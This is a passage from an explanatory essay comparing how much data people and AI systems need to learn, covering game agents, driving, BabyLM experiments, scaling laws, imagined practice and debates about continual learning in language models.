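The most extreme figures come from programs that learned a game with no relevant experience. AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level in 2019. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game, and then played against versions of itself. DeepMind didn't report the total length of that self-play, but the LessWrong essay derives it from the published details. Twelve learners each received about 25,000 new steps a second, each step covered 0.369 seconds of game time, and training lasted 44 days:

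12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds

That is about 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play.

The figure is a total for all twelve learners, so each had about 1,100 years. People also know what soldiers, walls and maps are before they first play. AlphaStar is also old. A newer agent, the model-based EfficientZero V2 from the previous section, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. It failed badly on others, scoring 100 points on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000.

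EfficientZero is data-efficient partly because it reuses old experience and simulates new experience. Byrnes argues that both should still count when we compare machines with people. A person who replays a chess game in their head isn't taking in much else at the time, so in people replay takes the place of new experience.

Driving is a better test of how people learn when they already have a lifetime's experience. Sutskever thought a teenager needs about ten hours of practice to learn to drive, and others say a few dozen. Thirty hours at 30 miles an hour is 900 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, roughly 220,000 times as many. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system.

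These numbers aren't really comparable. Not every mile on the road becomes training data, and both companies also train their systems in simulators. New drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, so the teenager is aiming at a lower standard. Above all, the teenager has spent 16 or 17 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do next.

Byrnes accepts all this and agrees that comparing 30 hours with Waymo's data is unfair, but he claims that the gap remains in a fair comparison. Suppose a learning program spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then had 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes holds that no known general-purpose algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

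The essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 would have a 60% chance of driving as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Such a model would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer, which could explain why nobody has tried it. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times as long as a learner practices but less than the total time a teenager has been awake.

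Byrnes makes the stronger case here, since his opponent conceded that some ideas are still missing, particularly for building a world model that carries over to new tasks. But his argument shows only that there is a gap in data efficiency. Nobody has compared people and language models given matched life experience, so nobody knows whether the gap is tenfold or ten-thousandfold.

### Learning from a few examples

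The gap is smallest when the model only has to learn from its prompt. A leading model can often pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once. People would struggle to do either with less. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard.

But language models need a lot of data before they can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by prompting them, but gave up because in-context learning doesn't develop reliably from so little text. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the words a 12-year-old has encountered. A child can learn a new word like "ibex" in an afternoon, long before encountering 100 million words.

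### The gap under each way of counting

The last column divides the AI system's data by the person's, so a number below 1 means that the person had more.

| What is counted | Person | AI system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words met by age 12, against Qwen 3's corpus | 100 million | 27 trillion | 270,000 |
| Raw sensory bits by about age 19, against stored text | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0014 |
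| Bits from the eyes by age 12, against information in text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.06 |
| Sensory bits for a deafblind 12-year-old, against information in text | At most 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | At least 12 |
| Words needed for basic grammar (BLiMP) | About 50 million | 100 million, often read ten times | 2, or 20 with rereading, for a slightly lower score |
| Words needed to form questions correctly | About 50 million | Not achieved with 50 million | Unknown |
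| Time spent playing StarCraft II | Under a year | 13,300 years | Over 13,000 |
| Miles driven, ignoring earlier experience | 900 | 200 million (Waymo) | 220,000 |
| Driving practice after matched life experience | About 30 hours | Never tested | Unknown |
| Examples of a new notation in a prompt | One or a few | One or a few | About 1 |
| Actions in a new ARC-AGI-3 game | Human standard | About half as many (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.5 |

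## What explains the difference in data efficiency?

People and language models differ in many ways that could affect how much data they need. Their networks have different structures and sizes, they predict different things, and they start out with different knowledge. People also rehearse experiences in their heads and choose much of what they learn from. (Marblestone would put evolved reward functions first, but that idea is still a conjecture.)

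Researchers can test most of these causes by changing only one feature of an artificial network and measuring how much data the change saves. Many experiments instead report how much a score rises on a fixed amount of data, which can make a useful change look trivial. In one study described below, a gain of less than two points on a knowledge test was equivalent to about 30% of the training text.

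### Architecture

The BabyLM Challenge gives every team the same limit on text, so it is a good place to look for better designs. In a standard transformer, each layer receives the unweighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. ELC-BERT, which won the 100-million-word track in 2023, instead learned how much weight to give each earlier layer. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, it scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.60 for the organizers' best baseline and 0.71 for Llama 2 70B, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

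Llama lost its lead because of a single test, which measures whether a model prefers grammatical patterns to superficial ones, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the". Without that test, Llama would have come out slightly ahead, so the result is weak evidence that a better design can make up for having about 15,000 times less text. The new weighting probably wasn't what won the competition, either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) cites later work that got similar scores without it.

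The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, averaged 75.7% on the text benchmarks, against 64.8% for the best baseline. It combined the layer weighting with gates on its attention and a mixture of two training objectives, so its score can't show which change mattered. Hu's team tried to separate such effects with a regression across the year's entries:

| What the team changed | Associated change in average score |
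|---|---|
| Built a new dataset | +4.8 |
| Training objective | +4.5 |
| Architecture | +3.5 |
| Order of the training text (a curriculum) | −3.6, not quite statistically significant |
| Built in assumptions about language | −7.3 |

These are only associations, because teams chose their own methods and often combined several. Entries that used more computation also scored higher, and the best ones tended to train on the text many times. In 2025 the organizers limited training to ten passes through the text, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limit in the 2026 rules. Among the 2025 entries, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and scores in the two text-only tracks, and no new entry in the 100-million-word track matched GPT-BERT on language tasks.

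Larger experiments can measure the saving in data directly. Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention, which is an elaborate way to find out what the previous word was. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, added a simpler link between neighbouring tokens, called a Canon layer:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and the network learns four weights for each coordinate of hₜ. In artificial tasks where a model had to follow a chain of links without writing anything down, Canon layers at least doubled the length of chain that transformers could follow. When models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, most of the differences between designs were too small to distinguish from noise, since retraining with a different random seed could move a score by 2 to 4 percentage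 points.

In Part 4.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. The differences were now clear. At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and it finished 1.8 points ahead. The saving was 25% to 32% across the three sizes trained on a trillion tokens, although Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the parameters. (The Canon models also encoded word order slightly differently, so the layers may not deserve all the credit.)

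The 64 models did badly on a question that most people would find trivial. Allen-Zhu gave each model three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and nearly every model stayed within five points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the text gave the birth year directly and contained nothing irrelevant, every model found it at least 99% of the time.

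Writing out the intermediate step would turn the question into two of these easy ones, which helps explain why chains of thought are so useful. The failure seems to come more from the training text than from the design. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters learn to follow longer chains when their training data contain plenty of them, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pre-training. Larger models may well learn the skill from ordinary text, but a trillion tokens, thousands of times what a child hears, didn't make it reliable in any of the 64.

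### Action, hierarchy and memory

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, propose a more radical redesign. They start from predictive coding, a theory in which each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it and receives back the errors in its predictions. They argue that language models lack three things that recent versions of the theory include:

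- **Action tied to prediction.** When the brain orders a movement, it also sends a copy of the command to the areas that predict sensations, so that they can anticipate the result. In mice, upcoming movements influence activity in almost the whole cortex.
- **Hierarchy.** Higher areas represent longer stretches of time and larger wholes, so a plan or an object can be put together from parts that the brain already knows.
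- **Episodic memory.** The hippocampus stores particular events for later use.

A language model can write "This avocado is soft", but it has never pressed one and felt it give. Rao's team therefore proposes giving a model two sets of networks that work at several levels of abstraction, one to choose actions and one to predict their results.

The evidence for the parts of this proposal is thin. Small systems built on the same theory have learned to break objects into parts and to navigate by planning at two levels, and keeping the predictor separate from the policy made the predictor easier to reuse on new tasks. Among language models, the closest test of the first component is the training described earlier, in which agents learned to predict the results of their actions and then did better at household tasks. Systems that look up stored documents have a crude kind of episodic memory. None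 of this work measured how much data the components would save. Rao and colleagues also cite poor results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a symptom of what is missing, but this evidence is less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra has achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

The 2024 BabyLM challenge directly tested a simpler form of grounding by letting teams train on images as well as 100 million words. Hu and colleagues report that no entry beat the organizers' own image-and-text baselines. The best of these averaged 65.2% on the text tests, compared with 64.8% for the best text-only baseline. Training on images barely improved these models' language, though captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects and talking about them.

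### The learning rule

Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts them all together. The brain almost certainly doesn't do exactly this. Among other problems, error signals would have to travel backwards through connections that mirror the forward ones. If the brain had a much better learning rule, that could explain much of the difference in data efficiency.

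There is little sign that the brain's learning rule explains the difference in data efficiency. Rao and colleagues note that under certain assumptions, predictive coding changes a network's connections in the same way as backpropagation. It would then be a biological way of getting the same result, and no more efficient. The LessWrong essay on data efficiency adds that other biologically plausible rules currently do worse than backpropagation on large networks.

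Improvements to how developers apply backpropagation have also disappointed. Developers of new optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into changes to the weights, had reported savings of 29% to 50% over the standard optimizer. Allen-Zhu cites a careful comparison at 1.2 billion parameters in which researchers tuned the standard optimizer properly and found a best saving of 9%.

### Predicting any part from any other

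A next-token predictor learns from ten predictions on a ten-token text, each with one fixed context. A learner that predicted every token from every possible selection of the other nine would have 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 predictions to learn from. Many of these would be nearly useless or would repeat one another, but the learner could clearly get more from the same text.

Marblestone suggested to Patel that the cortex might learn through something like omnidirectional inference, in which any part of the input can be predicted from any other. One area might predict sights from sounds, while another predicts that a muscle is about to tense. Patel asked whether developers could get the same effect by showing a model later tokens as well as earlier ones and training it to predict everything from everything. Marblestone thought this might work but wasn't sure. A network trained to fill a gap in the middle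 of a sequence may be unable to fill one on the left. A brain might be able to decide on the spot what to treat as known and what to infer, perhaps by using a different method of inference.

Masked language models are trained on text with some tokens hidden, often 15% to 30%, and predict the hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Each pass teaches the model about fewer tokens than next-token prediction would, but the next pass hides different ones, so the model can keep learning from the same text for more passes. Diffusion language models vary the hidden share from almost none of the tokens to all of them.

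The cleanest comparison among the BabyLM results comes from three versions of GPT-BERT. Charpentier and colleagues used the same design and the same 100 million words for all three, but changed how much of the training was next-token prediction and how much was filling in masked tokens. These are their scores on language tasks:

| Share of next-token training | Tested with masked prediction | Tested with next-token prediction |
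|---|---|---|
| 93.75% | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| 50% | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| 6.25% | 63.0 | 57.8 |

Moving almost all of the training from one objective to the other changed the score in the first column by one point. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats several BabyLM tests as supplementary because their scores seem noisy, so a difference this small means little. GPT-2, trained only on next-token prediction, scored 55.4, but its architecture also differs from GPT-BERT's. Every version of GPT-BERT had some masked training, so a small amount of it could provide most of the benefit.

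A diffusion model won the 2025 award for language tasks in this track with a score of 58.4, well below the best GPT-BERT baseline. In the 10-million-word track, the winner focused on hiding tokens it predicted poorly, and scored 58.3 against 57.3 for the best baseline.

The limit of ten passes may have put diffusion at a disadvantage. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models overtook next-token models when text was scarce and computation plentiful, because they kept learning from repeated text for longer. Training a model to fill in any missing part of a text therefore seems to save data mainly by using more computation on the same text.

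A model can also learn to predict its own next hidden state along with the next token. In the 10-million-word track, this raised one model's score by 1.9 points on grammar and 2.7 on world knowledge, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. But the improved version had about 10% more parameters, and the comparison used only one random seed. All these experiments use only text, so they don't test Marblestone's idea, which includes predicting one sense from another.

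### Size and repetition

Large networks learn more from each example than small ones. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for this, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss is roughly

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The first term is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows, so a larger model can reach the same loss with less data.

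The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Under the formula, its size term is about 0.17 and its data term about 0.02, so nearly all of its avoidable loss comes from its small size. An enormous model, with a size term close to zero, could do as well with a data term of almost 0.20, which would require only about 100 billion tokens, some 350 times fewer. Part of the data gap therefore results from developers' choice to train small models on more text, which they had good reason to make because text has been plentiful and small models are cheaper to run.

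The possible reduction in data is much smaller for a model whose size and data are better balanced. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, making it larger could have reduced the data it needed by a factor of about seven at most. An infinitely large model that read only a child's 100 million words would have a loss of about 4.0, compared with about 2.0 for the small Qwen model. It would typically assign the correct next token a probability of about 2%, while the Qwen model would assign it about 13%.

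The formula is only rough at such extremes. Hoffmann's team fitted it mostly to models with fewer than 16 billion parameters, and it assumes that a model trains on each text once. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text. With more repetition, a model starts to memorize the text and gets worse at predicting other text.

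*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how far developers could push this with 200 million tokens and as much computation as they liked. That is about 150 million words, close to what a child encounters. Konwoo Kim and colleagues combined four measures:

1. They trained on the same text many times.
2. They used much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero and so discourages memorizing.
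3. They made the networks larger.
4. They trained several networks independently and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

Together, these measures reduced the data needed by an estimated factor of 5.17. The team obtained this figure by extending the trend in their results to the limit of ever larger networks and ensembles. The final model can be much smaller, though, because a single network one-eighth the size of an ensemble could learn from the ensemble and keep 83% of the benefit. When the team applied the methods to further training of a model on mathematical text, they reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5.

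A model can also learn more from a text by rewriting it. In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, described in the LessWrong essay, a model learned to write one document from another on a related subject, then generated new documents from its own training corpus. Adding these to the training data produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text.

The essay suggests that the brain's size helps it learn from less data. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models. An animal can't extend its lifetime to collect more data, so evolution would have favoured a very large network that learns as much as possible from each experience. On this view, self-driving cars need so many miles partly because their networks have to fit in the car. Tesla's current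 onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators, so the lack of a simulator can't explain why their cars need so many miles.

Byrnes grants that this "is a story that hangs together", but he doesn't believe it. He points out that a brain differs from a giant language model in more than size. The brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a world model, and doesn't learn by direct imitation the way a language model does when trained to predict the next token. The microscopic circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He has guessed that a system with human-like learning could train on one consumer gaming processor, which would be impossible if the brain's efficiency depended on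 hundreds of trillions of parameters.

His list shows that other causes could contribute, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant. The argument for size is also incomplete, because it counts one synapse as one parameter and nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. The experiments suggest that size and repetition can save a lot of data, but the savings measured in artificial networks are much too small for a network trained on as many words as a child encounters to match the knowledge of a leading model.

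### Imagined experience

An agent with a world model can train on simulated experience, which may be the most powerful way to reduce the real experience it needs. The standard test of data efficiency is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each game. At four frames per action and 60 frames a second, that is a little under two hours of play.

EfficientZero V2 makes the most of those two hours in three ways, as the LessWrong essay explains:

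1. It learns to compress each screen into a short description, and to predict how the description and the reward will change after each possible action.
2. Before it moves, it samples a few actions, imagines what would follow each one, and spends most of its simulations on the promising ones.
3. It returns to old experiences with its improved model and works out what it should have done, so the same experience teaches it something new.

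Researchers report scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human standard:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the 26 games. The mean is much higher because the agent far outscores people on a few games.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) took this further in the game Minecraft. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, then practised entirely inside the simulator. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of successive decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the real game. It did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' keystrokes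 and mouse movements.

Byrnes counts imagined practice as experience when comparing machines with people, because a person's rehearsal takes the place of new experience. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, which played 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

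Some rehearsal requires very little new experience, though. A sleeping rat replays a run in a fraction of a second, so it could fit many replays into a night. One reader of the essay suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible. Without an estimate of how much a brain rehearses, nobody can compare how much EfficientZero and a person each practice in imagination. Whichever way the argument goes, the Atari result matters to developers who are short of real data, because it shows that an agent can replace a great deal of real experience with computation, at least in a small world with fixed rules.

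### Prior knowledge

People may seem to learn quickly because they are using things they learned earlier. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and fetches a key. They made several versions that worked exactly the same way but looked different. In some, plain blocks replaced the recognizable objects. Others filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces the player could stand on, made similar objects look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

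Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. Hiding the main clues about objects all at once raised the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing sequences of moves. The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were made little difference to the agent, because it started with no knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

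Prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster at this game. The full benefit is probably larger, since the players still knew how to see, steer and reason about cause and effect. The experiment can't show how much of that knowledge came from evolution and how much from experience.

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) gave a neural network a useful prior. They generated many small artificial languages from simple rules and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn a new one from a few examples. It learned these languages about as well as a program with the rules built in, while an ordinary network needed far more examples. A prior helps most when the new task closely resembles what it was built for, and when the team trained both networks on English spoken to children, the one with the prior did only slightly better.

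Even training on data that has nothing to do with language can help a network learn language. The LessWrong essay describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a transformer on moving patterns in a grid. Each pattern followed a different hidden rule, which the network had to work out to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, the network learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a network that began with ten times as much web text. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers reset the network's attention weights after the grid training, which suggests that the network had learned a general way of finding rules in its context.

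These experiments support the view that much of a person's learning speed comes from what they already know. They don't explain why a child can build this prior knowledge from a few years of experience, whereas a language model gets its own from trillions of tokens.

### Choosing what to learn from

Children ask questions, pick up whatever interests them and ignore the rest, whereas a language model in pre-training reads whatever comes next. In principle, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far less data. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden cutoff between 1 and 1,000, and each example shows whether one number is above or below the cutoff. It needs ten examples if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, but if the numbers arrive at random, it will typically need more than a thousand to be certain.

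Real learning problems are rarely this simple, and the gains for language have been smaller. Ordering the text so that a model trains on easier material first has been among the most popular ideas in the BabyLM Challenge, but it has seldom helped. However, the developer usually chooses the order, so this isn't a good test of what a learner could gain by choosing for itself.

Mayer Martins and colleagues came closer by giving the model feedback on its own writing. Their small model wrote stories, and a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity. A model trained on 90 million words before this stage ended up with higher scores than one trained on 500 million words without it. The feedback stage used only a million words of input, so the team calculated a saving of 410 million words.

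That count leaves out the small model's own text and the teacher's training data. The small model also learned from the 331,200 stories it wrote, which were up to 100 tokens each, or as many as 33 million tokens in total. The teacher had trained on trillions of tokens. It also scored the final stories as well as the practice ones. The feedback raised the model's score on keeping track of objects in a story from 30.3% to 33.1%, but had little effect on most other language tests. It also did almost nothing for a model trained on only 20 million words. In the wider competition, Charpentier and colleagues concluded that learning from a teacher is not yet as effective as training on natural text alone.

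Developers can also choose better data for a model. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, the best 8-billion-parameter transformer matched Llama 3.1 8B on standard tests with about one-fifteenth of the training tokens. The version without Canon layers did almost as well, so most of the saving must have come from something else, most likely the corpus, which its makers had filtered for quality and partly rewritten with a language model. Parents do something similar when they simplify and rephrase what they say to a child. But the model that did the rewriting had learned from a great deal of text, which the count of training tokens leaves out.

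### How much the causes explain

The savings measured in language models explain only part of the gap. Canon layers reduce the text needed by a factor of about 1.4, Kim's methods by 5.2 and training on grid patterns by perhaps 1.5. If these savings multiplied, the three together would reduce it about elevenfold. The combined reduction would probably be smaller, because the methods make up for some of the same weaknesses. The largest effects, from imagined practice and prior knowledge, were measured in games, and no experiment has yet shown savings of that size in learning language.

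| Possible cause | Shown | Suggested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Canon layers save about 30% of training text at 8 billion parameters | Other designs help small models by a few points | Rao's full design in a language model |
| Learning rule | New optimizers save 9% at most in a careful test | The brain's rule is no better than backpropagation | The brain's actual rule, which is unknown |
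| Filling in any missing part | Diffusion models gain more from repeated text | A little masked training may give most of the benefit | Omnidirectional inference across the senses |
| Size and repetition | About 5 times less text, by extending a measured trend | The brain's size makes it efficient | A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses |
| Imagined experience | Above-human median score on Atari after two hours of play | Replay does the same for animals | How much people rehearse, and how much data it saves them |
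| Prior knowledge | People take over 10 times as long when familiar cues are hidden | Grid patterns and artificial languages give networks a useful head start | A model with a child's prior knowledge and a child's data |
| Choosing data | Feedback on a model's own stories improves its storytelling | Filtered and rewritten text saves a lot of data | A language model that chooses its own experience from the start |

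## Can a language model keep learning after training, as a brain does?

A person's brain keeps changing with experience, while a deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and that Sutskever later agreed. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools that use language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. He found that the models never got better at the job as an employee would, because he had no way to give them lasting feedback. In March 2026 Byrnes went further and argued that no amount of text in a prompt could make up for the lack of continual learning.

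### Byrnes's argument

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains and game-playing agents have rules for permanently changing their own weights. Over millions of steps, these changes can take a learner from random behaviour to expert skill.
2. A trained language model has fixed weights. In use, it can adapt only through its activations, the temporary results of its computation on the text in front of it.
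3. A model that imitates a learner picks up what the learner does at each stage, but not the algorithm that moves the learner from one stage to the next.
4. In practice, activations alone can't reproduce what millions of weight changes do.
5. So a longer prompt or better notes can't replace years of study.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict each move of a deep Q-network as the Q-network learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million moves. The transformer's weights are then frozen. If the Q-network kept training, it would continue to find strategies that nobody had shown it, but Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it, but no real computer could do that search.

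His other example is a model trying to learn a new science, unlike anything in its training data, from a textbook in its prompt. He suggests removing everything that depends on linear algebra from a model's training text, then giving the model linear algebra textbooks to read. Nearly every sentence in them would connect one unfamiliar idea to another. A student who works through such a book for months can return to an early page and find that it now makes sense, because her brain has changed. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, and Byrnes predicts that it could not solve tricky problems or develop the subject further.

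He adds that the argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also says it doesn't apply to a system that keeps training the model's weights, since that would be a real learning algorithm. He expects somebody to invent a good algorithm of this kind eventually, but doubts that training language models on their own output would work.

The first two premises are true of brains and of language models as developers usually deploy them. The third matters less than it seems. Readers pointed out that leading models learn through reinforcement as well as imitation, and Byrnes conceded that he had conflated several claims. But the fourth premise applies to any model with fixed weights, regardless of how it was trained, and most of the argument depends on it.

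### Learning without changing weights

A network can run a learning algorithm in its activations, at least on a small scale. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how attention can have the same effect as a weight update.

Suppose a learner has to find w in the rule y = wx from two examples: x = 1 gives y = 2, and x = 2 gives y = 4. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly adjusts w to reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.2, w goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. For a new input of x = 3, the prediction goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6.

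The prediction after the first step can also be written without w:

prediction = (η/N) × (y₁x₁x + y₂x₂x + …)

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of examples and x is the new input. With the numbers above, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, as before. The formula adds up the answers in the examples, giving more weight to those whose inputs match the new one. A simplified attention layer computes this kind of sum, so one layer can produce the same result as one step of gradient descent, and each further layer can add another step.

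When von Oswald's team trained a single layer of this kind on random problems, the layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. They expected this to explain only part of in-context learning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and so needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

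Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few weight updates in this way, but he objects that it can't imitate enough of them. A model with 100 layers has room for about 100 updates in a row, even if a second-order method makes each one more effective. Training a Q-network takes millions of updates, each building on the last.

Chain of thought gets around this limit, since a 100-layer model that writes 100,000 tokens runs 10 million layers in sequence. But the last layer's results can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens.

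Some of Byrnes's readers thought this was enough. They argued that a model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and build on it in later passes. Reinforcement learning, they thought, could also teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes replied that the model's notes are like more pages of a textbook. He argued that at every token, the model would still have to make sense of eigenvectors within a single pass, without first having learned about matrices.

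That reply assumes that no explanation could make a difficult new idea usable in one pass. This may be true of eigenvectors, but nobody has tested it. GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can discover rules, write them down and use them for the rest of a game. However, those rules involved familiar things such as routes and guards, so the notes don't show whether a model could do the same with a new branch of mathematics.

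### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues had already tried something close to Byrnes's Breakout example in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many small tasks and saved the history of each run, from clumsy early attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of history covering several attempts. To predict well, the transformer has to account for the improvement in play across those attempts.

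In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid. The key and door can be arranged in 81 × 81 = 6,561 ways, and the transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. With its weights frozen, it improved from one attempt to the next and became nearly perfect on arrangements that were mostly new to it. It also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm did slightly better in the end. Training on histories of learning mattered, because a transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore.

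Byrnes thinks this line of research is misleading. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss may then beat it in five minutes, but only because they know about the boss, not because they have become a better learner. Likewise, the transformer might have learned a good routine for dark rooms, such as searching until a reward appears and then going back there. Byrnes suggested that a better test would be to cut off the training histories before the teacher has mastered the task and see whether the student overtakes the teacher.

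Laskin's team didn't do this. Their transformer did improve on weak play in its prompt, but it had seen excellent play in training, because its training histories continued until the teacher had mastered each task. The best evidence against Byrnes comes from a gambling game with ten options. The rewards were nearly always on odd-numbered options in training and on even-numbered ones in the test, yet the transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated. So fixed weights can hold a learning procedure that works on somewhat different problems, but these results don't show one that keeps inventing strategies as a Q-network can.

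### Notes, databases and memory

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Patel in 2025 by calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models fail at Patel's tasks because nobody gives them the information an employee picks up. Everything published on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate. Some models could already read that much in one prompt, but Lambert had never tried giving it to them. He expected better memory and retrieval to produce something that looks just like continual learning. But he accepted that this might not be enough for what some AI leaders call superintelligence, and that tasks like original research in biology require skills that models still have to learn through training.

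Others have made the same point with databases. If an agent saves a user's favourite colour and looks it up a year later, they argue, it has learned something lasting. Whether this counts as continual learning depends partly on the definition. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learner's state as a pair (θ, s), where θ is the weights and s is whatever else the learner keeps, such as stored examples. Under this definition, a change to either can count. Byrnes doesn't mind what people call it, but he objects that a database can supply facts only to someone who already understands them.

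Developers have mainly deployed memory of this kind. Lambert described memory across chats in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 relied on OpenAI's memory features. Developers also use what they learn from deployment to train their next model, so a series of models can learn from experience even if no single model does.

Developers hesitate to change the weights of a model in use partly because they would have to check it again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one particular set of weights.

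Experiments on how well memory works have had mixed results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on sequences of changing tasks. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that agents with a record of past experience wasted less effort on repeated exploration but sometimes skipped checks that the new task needed, as experienced people also do. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaaS* that, on one adversarial task, updating the weights during deployment helped more with future tasks than in-context learning did and caused less forgetting.

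### Writing documents into the weights

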